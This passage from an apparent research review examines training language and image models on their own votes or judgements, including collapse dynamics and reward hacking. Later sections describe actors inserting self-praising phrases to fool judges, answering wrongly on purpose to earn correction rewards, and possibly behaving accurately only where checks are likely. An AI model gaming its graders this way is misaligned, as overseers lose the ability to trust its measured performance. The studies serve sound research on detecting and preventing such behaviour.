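These small sets did not make the model collapse. To test whether their size was the reason, He and colleagues trained the same model with majority votes on random subsets of DAPO-17k, containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and each problem in the largest set about once.

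Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer. With 512 or more, the reward from votes kept rising as true accuracy fell. The team repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed, and those with 512 always did. The team tested no sizes between 128 and 512, so the boundary for this model could lie anywhere in that range, and other models may have a different one.

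With 32 problems, the samples soon agreed on almost every answer, and accuracy on the training problems plateaued at a high level, as the sharpening theorem predicts.

According to He and colleagues, training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, while training on a large set shifts its behaviour as a whole. They cite the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which reached 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This evidence is weak because they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, not on other tasks, where a general shift would matter. The larger divergence could also be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

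He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without showing it the answers, and its accuracy rose both on those problems and on AIME 2024. When they trained it the same way on all of DAPO-17k, its accuracy rose and then fell, as usual. So a small set of unlabelled questions seems fairly safe to train on, at least for this model and this kind of reward.

### A race between separate problems and a shared bias

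Ding proposes an explanation for the size effect. Suppose there are $N$ training problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of answer A on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects all the problems, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of $v$'s effect. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a habit such as writing short answers or preferring a particular number.

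When three samples vote, the average push on a problem is $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, as in the section on sharpening, where $p$ is the probability of answer A. It is positive if the model favours A and negative if it favours B. On average, each training step then changes the log-odds by

$$\Delta z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F(z_j).$$

The first term is the sharpening that comes from the problem's own training signal. Each of the $N$ problems supplies only $1/N$ of the total signal, so this term shrinks as the set grows. The second term is the shared bias, which depends on the average push from all the problems and doesn't shrink with $N$.

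If the model favours A on half the problems and B equally strongly on the other half, the average push is zero, but noise in training soon disturbs this balance. Suppose the log-odds of the favoured answer start at 0.5 on every problem, a probability of 62 percent, and noise then shifts every problem by 0.1 towards A. The problems that favour A now have log-odds of 0.6 and get a push of 0.067 towards A, while those that favour B have log-odds of 0.4 and get a push of 0.047 towards B. The average push is about 0.01 towards A, so the shift grows.

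If the problems instead start at log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88 percent, the same shift produces pushes of 0.076 towards A and 0.084 towards B. The average push is now back towards B, so the shift shrinks. The dividing line is at log-odds of 1.32, or 79 percent, where $F$ is largest.

The outcome depends on a race. Each problem's own sharpening carries it past 79 percent, where it resists the shared bias, but this takes longer in a larger set. Meanwhile the bias keeps growing at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the set. If the problems start with log-odds $a$, the logarithm of the bias grows by up to $\lambda^2 N \ln[F^*/F(a)]$, where $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the maximum of $F$. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when this quantity reached about 2.6, which corresponds to a bias about 13 times its original size. The critical number of problems is therefore

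$$N_c = \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

For $a = 0.5$, $F(a)$ is 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the critical number of problems is 2.6 / (0.04 × 0.514), or about 126. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.1 quadruples it to about 506. The simulations, which included real sampling and voting, gave about 100 for $\lambda = 0.2$ and 536 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

The close match between these numbers and the 128 and 512 of He and colleagues means little, because Ding chose the values of $\lambda$ and nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a language model. The constant 2.6 also comes from fitting the simulations. So the formula explains why a threshold would exist, but it doesn't predict where it lies for a given language model.

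Ding's simulations normally visit every problem 300 times, so larger sets get more training steps, whereas He and colleagues fixed the number of steps. The equation suggests that set size should still have an effect when steps are fixed, because sharpening finishes early on small sets, which stops the bias from growing further. But once a set is too large for sharpening to finish in 600 steps, adding problems should make little difference.

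The simulations supported several other predictions. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 problems moved the threshold only from 355 to 765. When every problem started above 79 percent, none changed its answer in any of 18 configurations, including some with ten times as much training. A set in which 30 percent of the problems were uncertain and the rest confident could still collapse, but only at around 14,700 problems.

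### How useful transfer can prevent collapse

In the basic model, problems influence one another only through a bias towards the same answer. They could also help one another in a better way, if becoming more confident about one problem makes the model more confident in its own preferred answers to the others. All problems would then pass the 79 percent line sooner. Ding gives this second influence a strength $\mu$, and the critical number becomes

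$$N_c = \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)] - 2.6\,\mu^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.03 increases the threshold from 506 to about 930. The denominator reaches zero when $\mu$ is about 0.044, and above that the formula predicts no collapse at any size. No simulated run with $\mu$ of 0.05 or more collapsed, even with 32,768 problems.

He and colleagues' results on two unseen problems may be an example of this second influence, since training on one problem seems to have helped the model converge on its own most common answer to another. Nobody has measured both influences in the same language model, so we don't know whether the useful one is ever strong enough to offset the shared bias.

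### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, the starting versions were right on 82 to 92 percent of new inputs. Ding then trained them on their own majority votes in 924 runs, varying the number of problems, the network's design and the sampling temperature.

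The most convincing test of whether shared bias causes collapse changes only that bias. In one version, the network processes the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and uses the difference between the two outputs. Anything that pushes all outputs in the same direction cancels out, so this version has almost no shared bias. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed at the two highest strengths.

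The ordinary version, which has a strong shared bias, also collapsed more often with more problems. From one starting point, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Higher sampling temperatures, which make the network less certain of its answers, also led to more collapses. From another starting point, tripling the temperature raised the number of collapsed runs from 17 to 38 out of 42.

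The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured both kinds of influence in each starting network and used them to simulate the training and predict whether most runs would collapse, for each of 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems. The predictions were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for always predicting collapse.

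They were better at ranking runs by risk. Given a run that collapsed and one that didn't, the simulation rated the first as riskier 87 percent of the time. But this was mostly because it correctly predicted that networks without a shared bias are safe. Overall, it predicted collapse in 46 percent of runs, but 71 percent collapsed. For the most confident ordinary network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the bias, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

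One reason is that training changes how strongly problems influence one another. In one network, the protective influence fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. In the ordinary networks, these influences changed much less, so their unexpected collapses must have another cause, such as an uneven split between the two answers at the start.

To prevent collapse, Ding also tried adding a reward for keeping the two answers equally common across a batch. Seven of eight runs collapsed without this reward, and none of 24 did when it was strong enough, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave both answers about equally often, but it followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums. A developer who monitored only the variety of a model's answers would have missed this failure.

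These tests show that a shared bias can cause collapse in a small network. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism explains the size effect He and colleagues found. The size experiments and the theory also concern majority votes, not written judgements. A frozen judge's grades don't depend on how popular an answer is, so the feedback in Ding's equation wouldn't arise in the same form. But if the judge has a consistent bias, every training problem would still reinforce it. The growing length of answers in Yuan and colleagues' loop may be an example.

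### Models that grade their own pictures

Transfer between modalities is easiest to study in models that both read and produce images. Such a model may be better at judging images than at producing them. For example, it may notice that a picture shows five frogs when the prompt asked for seven, yet fail to draw seven itself. Several teams have tried to use this advantage in judging to train the model.

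In *SRUM*, Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) had Bagel, an open model, draw pictures for prompts that combine several objects, attributes and positions. An outside program marked regions of each picture. Bagel then checked which regions mattered for the prompt, graded each of them from −1 to 1, and graded the composition as a whole. The grades did not change during training.

Image models of this kind turn random noise into a picture step by step, and they learn by predicting the direction from one to the other. The method weights the prediction error by the grades. Its two loss terms add up to

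$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha R + \lambda_c)\,(v_\theta - v)^2\big],$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction, $v$ is the direction that leads to the model's own picture, $R$ is a region's grade, and $\alpha$ is the grade for the whole picture, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The constant $\lambda_c$ is 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a well-drawn region with a grade of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.22 and a poor one with a grade of −0.5 gets 0.1. The weight turns negative only if $\alpha R$ is below −0.5. Training therefore mostly imitates good regions more and bad regions less, and it pushes the model away from only the worst ones.

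Training raised Bagel's score from 82.2 to 86.6 on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures match such prompts. When the model first reasoned in writing about what to draw, the score rose from 84.5 to 88.4. The abstract reports a rise from 82.18 to 88.37, but that compares the original model without written reasoning to the trained model with it. A second model, BLIP3o, gained only 1.1 points. Qwen vision-language models graded the pictures for these scores. On older automatic measures, Bagel without written reasoning gained less, between 1.3 and 3.3 points in each category.

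Jin and colleagues also trained a control model on the same self-drawn pictures without grades. On T2I-ReasonBench, which has prompts that require reasoning, such as idioms, the original model scored 43.8, the control 45.4 and the model trained with grades 46.8, so just over half of the gain came from training on self-drawn pictures rather than from grading them. On GenEval, another test of objects and their attributes, the averages of the six published scores are 0.847 for the original, 0.830 for the control and 0.853 for the graded version. Grading mainly prevented a decline on this test, and little of the large gain on T2I-CompBench carried over.

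Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *UniCorn*, trained the same model without any outside prompts. Bagel wrote 5,000 prompts, drew eight pictures for each, and graded every picture from 0 to 10 after explaining its reasons. The model then trained on the best pictures together with three other kinds of examples made from the same material:

- **Captions.** Given the best picture, reproduce the prompt.
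- **Judgements.** Given a prompt and a picture, reproduce the reasons and the grade.
- **Reflections.** Given a worse picture and the judgement of it, produce the best one.

The model's score on T2I-CompBench rose by 6.3 points. On WISE, where a correct picture requires knowledge of the world, it rose from 50 to 55. Its score for drawing legible text rose from 24.4 to 46.8. The method also raised the WISE score of Janus-Pro, a model with a different architecture, from 35 to 42.

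### Better drawing with little change in reading

Neither experiment improved the model's reading of images. This table gives the scores of both teams' main versions, without written reasoning in the case of Jin and colleagues:

| | Jin and colleagues, before | After | Han and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing: T2I-CompBench | 82.2 | 86.6 | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| Reading: MME, perception | 1687 | 1673 | 1685 | 1660 |
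| Reading: MME, cognition | 701 | 677 | 696 | 677 |
| Reading: MMBench | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Reading: MMMU | 55.3 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| Reading: MMVP | 69.3 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 70.0 |

Some reading scores rose slightly and others fell slightly. This is unsurprising in Jin and colleagues' case, because their training updates the parameters that produce images and leaves the judge unchanged. Han and colleagues trained the model on captions and judgements, but these came from the model's own reading, so they added little new information. Han and colleagues acknowledge that reading did not improve and suggest repeated rounds as a next step.

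A model's understanding of images can also get much worse. When Han and colleagues trained only on the best pictures, without the other three kinds of examples, the perception score fell from 1685 to 311 and MMBench fell from 84.6 to 24.3. Image generation was still slightly better than before training, so a team that tested only the generated pictures wouldn't have noticed the damage. Leaving out only the judgement examples lowered the cognition score to 478, the largest loss from removing any one kind. In this experiment, practice at judging did more to preserve the model's understanding of images than to improve it.

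*Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (2025) reports more hopeful results with a method that also uses a model's reading to select training material for drawing. The method improved Janus-Pro's drawing by an average of 8 percent on T2I-CompBench++. The paper also reports better reading in both Janus-Pro and a second model, Show-o. Models gained more when their drawing lagged further behind their reading, and they gained most on the types of task with the widest gap. This is consistent with the judging advantage driving the improvement, though those tasks also supplied more of the training examples.

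It is therefore unclear whether training on drawing improves reading. Janus-Pro and Show-o may have had more room to improve than Bagel, or the choice of training examples may have mattered. Comparing the methods on one model, with the same number of examples, would help answer the question.

### Whether the judge looks at the picture

A model can judge a claim about an image without using the image, and its verdict may be right or confidently wrong. For example, it might describe a fridge in a photograph of a kitchen because kitchens usually have one, then approve that description for the same reason. Training on such verdicts would strengthen the model's reliance on associations learned from text. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding*, an earlier method for vision-language models, runs repeated rounds of DPO with a reward that, according to Jin and colleagues, includes visual constraints. Such constraints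 help only if they depend on what the image shows.

Part of the problem disappears when a model grades its own pictures. Han and colleagues compare eight pictures generated from the same prompt, so a judge that read only the prompt would choose at random, and training on its choices would amount to training on ungraded pictures. But the control by Jin and colleagues shows that such training can raise some scores by itself, so better pictures alone don't prove that the judge chose well.

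Jin and colleagues also compared Bagel's grades with those of the final evaluator. The correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for an outside vision-language model. This suggests that Bagel was a competent judge, but the correlation covers pictures from many different prompts. A judge could achieve some of that correlation by giving low grades to every picture whose prompt asks for seven objects, since those pictures usually fail. It would be more informative to compare grades only among pictures of the same prompt, and to give the judge a prompt with the wrong picture to see whether the grade falls.

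Replacing the judge had little effect on the results. Bagel scored 88.4 on T2I-CompBench after training on its own grades, 87.5 with grades from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 88.0 with grades from a 32-billion-parameter one. The final evaluator was also a Qwen model, so any bias towards its own model family should have favoured the versions graded by Qwen. Han and colleagues used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters both to write the prompts and to judge the pictures. Scores were 2.3 points higher on OneIG, a broad test of picture quality, 0.6 higher on another drawing test and 1 point lower on WISE.

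Self-judging clearly led only on UniCycle, a test that Han and colleagues devised. The model draws a picture from a prompt, then answers questions about what the prompt asked for, using only its picture. The original model answered every question correctly for 36.6 percent of prompts, the version trained with the outside judge for 40.0 percent, and the self-judged version for 46.5 percent. The training captions had taught almost the same skill, recovering a prompt from a self-drawn picture. A model could also do well by drawing pictures that it reads correctly but other viewers don't. Since training with the outside judge worked about as well on the other drawing tests, some of the lead on UniCycle probably reflects better agreement between how the model draws and how it reads its own pictures.

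The reading tests in both papers use images, so their results can't show whether self-judged training on images affects text-only tasks such as mathematics or writing.

### What transfer seems to depend on

The most basic condition for learning to carry over is that the model can already reach the right answer. He and colleagues tested this on only two unseen problems, both where improvement was expected. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* found that wider gaps went with larger gains, which is consistent with this condition, but neither experiment included a matched group where improvement should have failed.

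The evidence on shared bias is stronger in one respect, because Ding removed the cause and then put it back. Applying the result to language models is an inference, as is the idea that a bias in written grades would spread the same way.

Whether learning carries over probably also depends on which weights the training changes. Two of the controls trained Bagel only on images it had generated itself. The perception score hardly changed in Jin and colleagues' control, going from 1687 to 1682, but fell to 311 in Han and colleagues' control. Jin and colleagues say they update only the parameters for producing images, while Han and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model without that limit. This would explain the different results, but the prompts and training settings also differed, and no experiment has varied only which weights are trained.

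It probably also matters whether the model's judgements keep feeding back into training. When Han and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 20,000, the pictures kept improving, whereas larger sets led to collapse in He and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues had the model grade everything before training began, so a bias that grew during training couldn't alter the grades. Shafayat and colleagues' finding that fixed labels make training more stable supports this explanation. Running several rounds of drawing, grading and training on sets of different sizes would show whether self-judged image models eventually collapse too.

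## Whether the model learns to exploit its own judge, and how much outside truth prevents it

A judge that grades nearly all of an actor's answers correctly at the start of training may still become unreliable later, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including wrong answers that the judge mistakenly accepts. If one kind of wrong answer reliably earns a high grade, the actor can end up writing little else. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it can happen whether or not the judge and the actor are the same model.

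### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers are right, 59.9 percent are ordinary wrong answers, and 0.1 percent are wrong answers that insist on their own correctness. As judge, the model gives these three kinds average grades of 0.9, 0.1 and 1. The ideal update from the section on sharpening multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, repeated rounds have this effect:

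| Round | Right answers | Insistent wrong answers | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.1% | 0.421 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.900 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.905 |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.950 |
| 9 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 0.995 |

Accuracy jumps at first because the ordinary wrong answers disappear. Meanwhile, the ratio of insistent wrong answers to right ones grows by a factor of 2.72 each round, but this barely affects accuracy until the insistent answers are common. The average grade never falls, so a team that watched only the grades would think the model was steadily improving.

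The judge in this example never changes and does not favour its own writing. A self-preference bonus that was the same for every answer would not change the shares in the table. Sharpening would favour whichever answer was most common at the start, but the eventual winner here started at one in a thousand. An actor that samples eight answers per prompt will rarely produce such an answer to any particular prompt, but across 5,000 prompts it will produce about 40. Because the actor uses the same weights for every prompt, rewarding those 40 can make similar answers more common on the other prompts.

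### More convincing wrong answers

In the single-author preprint *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this effect using one model as both solver and judge. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K school math problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of the answers, up from 72 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. In a control, Zhou kept the method and data but rewarded answers that matched the reference. Accuracy then rose by 3 points, and the judge didn't become noticeably more lenient.

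The judge's weights also changed in the main experiment, so it might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after the first round of training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Acceptance also rose when other models judged them, from 48 to 57 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76 to 92 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Even a rule that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree let through 55 percent of the later wrong answers.

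The difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m,$$

where $a$ is the actor's accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of right answers it rejects. The gap can't exceed $1-a$. Zhou concludes that models with high accuracy have little to exploit, and when the actor reasoned in writing and started at 76 to 88 percent accuracy, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. But the limit depends on the accuracy at that moment. If longer training makes the actor less accurate, the limit rises too.

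*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), another single-author preprint, used separate, frozen judges on the same kind of problem. The closest case to self-judging paired a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 actor with a judge of the same family and size. Over 150 steps, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 78 to 99 percent while accuracy fell from 61 to 43 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 66 to 78 percent and accuracy stayed at 61 percent. Rewarding the same actor for matching reference answers raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

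A stronger judge limited the damage in Wang's experiment but brought no detectable improvement. The larger judge accepted one answer that was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 rather than 41. Wang's judges returned a yes-or-no probability without first working through the solution, so they may have been easier to mislead than a judge that first checks the solution in writing.

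### One question, early gains and a late collapse

The fullest account of how such training develops is by Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their judge answers general questions about each solution, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is

$$r = \sum_{j,k} v_j\,w_k \ln p_{jk}.$$

Here $v_j$ and $w_k$ are fixed weights for judges and questions, and $p_{jk}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives the desired reply to question $k$. The main experiment used one judge and one question, so the reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes".

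Qwen3-4B-Base was both actor and judge, and the judge always used the actor's latest weights. For each GSM8K problem, the actor wrote six solutions and put each final answer in a box. The judge saw the problem, the full solution and the boxed answer, but no reference answer. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90, and over six trials it stayed close to that of a model trained on reference answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well.

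Part of that rise probably came from better formatting. The judge was instructed to treat any answer it couldn't find because of the format as incorrect, so a base model could earn a better reward just by putting its answer in the box. Wang's actors had already been trained on 2,000 worked solutions before training with a judge, and their accuracy then barely improved. The two studies also used different models and judges, so formatting may not explain the whole contrast.

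Rentschler and Roberts also added a question about whether the solution had between 200 and 500 characters, which nearly halved the length of the answers without a significant loss of accuracy. In another experiment, the actor's prompt included the correct answer during training and a random one at test time. Models trained on reference answers, or on the question about correctness, often argued for the random answer, because checking only final answers had rewarded them for defending whatever answer the prompt gave. A model trained on whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer still got more than 80 percent right.

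They then repeated the original self-judging run but kept training long after accuracy levelled off. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". One problem was to find how much more Danny had to spend to reach $18 after ordering $15 worth of food. The model gave the answer 12 before doing any work, totalled the order at $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

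A panel of judges didn't prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the actor and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that answers that mislead one judge tend to mislead others.

### Reference answers for one prompt in a hundred

In two further runs, Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for a fraction of the training prompts. With reference answers on 10 percent of prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 percent, or about 75 of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, it declined slightly but didn't collapse.

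Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness. However, their method trains the actor on its own solutions and never trains the judge to use the references. The actor's reward offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a misleading phrase makes the judge give "Yes" a probability of 99 percent for any answer, while correct answers without the phrase get 90 percent on average. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.01 and −0.105, so the phrase raises the reward by about 0.095 on each prompt without a reference. On a prompt with one, the judge can compare the wrong answer with the reference and might give "Yes" a probability of one in 10,000, which lowers the reward by about 9.2. The phrase then stops raising the average reward once about 1 percent of prompts have a reference.

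If the reward were the probability itself, the phrase would gain 0.09 and lose about 1, so about 8 percent of prompts would need references before using it lowered the average reward. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why references on a small share of prompts can be enough and why the share needed depends on the reward formula. Many implementations also divide each prompt's rewards by their spread, which would shrink the rare large penalties, but Rentschler and Roberts left out that step.

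The 1 percent of prompts with references were more effective because the references appeared only in the judge's prompt, so the actor couldn't tell which prompts had them. It also helped that all the prompts were the same kind of problem, so any phrase that earned a high score without a reference would be penalized when the judge had one.

The paper gives the length of the runs only relative to the point where accuracy levels off. For one small model on school mathematics, the references kept training stable over a period in which the model collapsed without them. Stopping early also avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires measuring true accuracy, which also takes outside truth.

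A developer with a reference answer for every question can still use self-judging for qualities that the references don't measure. *AudioRSI* does this, and its judge is a copy of the model that is updated only periodically. If a correct answer earns 1 and the weight on the self-judgement is below 1, a persuasive wrong answer cannot outscore a right one.

Rentschler and Roberts tested a similar combination on reading comprehension, supplementing reference answers with the model's own verdict on whether an answer relied on the supplied text. On questions like those in training, the combination averaged 57.0 percent accuracy, compared with 62.1 percent for reference answers alone. But on texts that contradicted common knowledge, the combination scored 70.4 percent, compared with 61.8 percent.

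### Answers that praise themselves

Large developers have also seen models learn to exploit their judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains models to predict what a computer environment will return after an action, such as the output of a terminal command. A language model judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. During training, the models learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into their predictions, or to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. These additions raised the grades without making the predictions more accurate.

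The team made three changes. For a subset of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives it either 0 or the full 25 points, and the team combines the judge's grades with these results at a nine-to-one ratio. The judge's instructions require an exact match where only one output is possible, so praise earns no points in those cases. The system also extracts the predicted output before grading so that the judge doesn't see the actor's reasoning.

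The team reports that training was stable when it used the grades and program checks together. The paper doesn't report a run that omits only the program checks, so the contribution of each change is unknown. It also doesn't identify the judge as the actor itself, so the case shows how an actor can exploit a written grade, whatever its source.

Access to the environment's true response was not enough to make a good reward. In another version, the judge saw that response and decided whether the current model's prediction or the original model's was closer to it. Training progressed slowly because the verdict was only a win or a loss, and became unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently.

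### Exploiting a reward that knows the answer

Having a reference answer for every question doesn't prevent exploitation if the reward favours the wrong behaviour. In *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Guo and colleagues trained vision-language models to answer a question about an image, assess their own answer, and give a final one. The reward compared both answers with the reference, so a mistaken self-assessment could not affect it.

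When correcting a wrong answer earned more reward than keeping a right one, the accuracy of first answers collapsed because the model learned to answer wrongly at first and then fix the mistake. When keeping a right answer earned more, the model hardly learned to correct itself.

Their remedy, AdaPO, sets the rewards for each question according to how often the model's first answers are wrong. With a threshold of 60 percent, the reward on a question with a 50 percent error rate might be 1.1 for keeping a right answer and 0.9 for correcting a wrong one. On the same scale, a question with an 80 percent error rate would have rewards of 0.8 for keeping and 1.2 for correcting. This still rewards the model for deliberately getting hard questions wrong at first, so whenever the reward for correcting is higher, AdaPO also increases the penalty for moving the first answer away from the reference model.

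The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after the model assesses its answer:

| | First answer | After self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| AdaPO without adaptive rewards | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| AdaPO without the adaptive penalty | 56.2% | 58.6% |

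Only the versions with adaptive rewards improved by assessing their own answers. In the versions without them, Wang and colleagues gave the same reward for keeping an answer as for correcting one. Equal rewards don't encourage the model to make deliberate mistakes so that it can correct them, but they leave it with the simpler habit of repeating its first answer.

### Answers the model can check for itself

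On some tasks the judge may need no reference, because the answer contains everything needed to check it. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Simonds and colleagues had used. Finding an expression that equals the target can take a long search, but checking one takes a few operations. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, and each model marked its own solutions right or wrong.

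Both models did much better than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the judge's agreement with a checking program fell as the actor began to exploit the judge. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50 percent, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. He and colleagues take this as evidence that self-verification resists reward hacking. They used the program only to measure the results, so nothing checked the judge during training.

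As in Simonds and colleagues' experiment, success depended on the judge's prompt. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two prompts. An instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80.

GSM8K answers are harder to check, because a final answer of 12 doesn't show whether it is right. The judge has to solve the problem itself or follow the actor's reasoning, where a misleading phrase can influence it. Zhou therefore made the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the actor's. When asked to recompute the result, the judge had accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. Committing first reduced this to 1.2 percent. When the new procedure was used as a training reward, the rate stayed at zero.

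A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of answers it wrongly accepts can't exceed its own error rate. In Zhou's experiment that error rate was about 7 percent, while the actor was wrong 80 percent of the time because Zhou had stopped it from reasoning in writing. An actor that reasoned as well as the judge would probably make many of the same mistakes. Agreement between them would then be much like a majority vote, with the same risk of rewarding a shared error.

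A program can do part of the checking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, describes a method that accepts a majority answer only if it comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Training with this method matched training on reference answers for three models across nine benchmarks.

*RLVP* (2026) compared a fixed rule with a critic that was the same model as the actor, on tasks where every attempt failed, so success alone couldn't distinguish the attempts. The rule worked with every random seed. The critic caught every violation the rule did but also raised false alarms about 6 percent of the time, and the actor learned nothing from it. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so changes in the critic weren't the cause.

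### Experts who grade the grader

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than Countdown expressions, and most have no single final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for them. They collected 17,503 problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample as 0 for a fatal error, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 1 for a complete proof. The judge's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its grade and $s$ is the mathematicians' grade.

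This let the judge earn the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it invented the flaws. The team therefore asked experts to grade the judge's critiques as well, trained a second checker on those grades, and multiplied the judge's reward by the second checker's score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the judge's grading stayed as accurate as before, but the quality was measured by the same checker used in the reward. Wu and colleagues' meta-judge had the same role without expert training, and it gradually came to favour high scores.

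The actor starts from the judge's weights and learns to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}},$$

provided that the output follows the required format. The trained judge grades the proof, and the assessment earns more the closer it comes to that grade and the better it explains it. If the judge gives a proof 0.5, an actor that also says 0.5 and gives sound reasons earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. Claiming a perfect proof with equally good reasons would earn only 0.50. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found errors.

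As the actor improves, its proofs become harder to grade. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced expert labels with an automatic procedure. The judge examines each proof many times, and the second checker reviews every fault it reports. If the second checker upholds enough critiques with the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no valid fault turns up, the proof gets 1. The procedure discards all other proofs or sends them to experts. The team says the automatic grades agreed well with expert opinion when checked.

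Experts also graded the finished model's competition work. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, so the training didn't collapse. But the paper has no comparable run without expert grades or without the second checker, so it can't show how much of either was necessary. He et al. cite this model in support of self-verification, but its judge began with far more outside truth than theirs did.

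### Whether outside truth prevents collapse or delays it

He and colleagues say that training on votes and confidence will inevitably collapse. Rentschler and Roberts say their own method is inherently vulnerable to reward hacking in long training, but report that a small share of reference answers stabilizes it. These conclusions are compatible because He and colleagues' claim doesn't cover written judgements or reference answers.

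It is harder to tell whether references remove the problem or only postpone it. The most stable vote-based run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, and *Checking the Checkers* cites a confidence reward that held for 150 steps in one study but failed in longer runs elsewhere. A few hundred stable steps are weak evidence that training will stay stable. The arithmetic above gives some reason to expect references to do more than postpone the problem, since a misleading phrase that loses reward on average shouldn't spread however long training lasts. But the arithmetic applies only to tricks that the references can expose.

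An actor could learn to be accurate on tasks where its answers are likely to be checked against a reference and persuasive on the rest. This is difficult to learn when references are assigned at random within a set of similar problems. It would be much easier if training also included essays and medical advice but only mathematics had references, because the actor could use the topic to predict whether a check is likely. None of these experiments tests this, which would require a long run with both kinds of task and independent human grades for the tasks without references.

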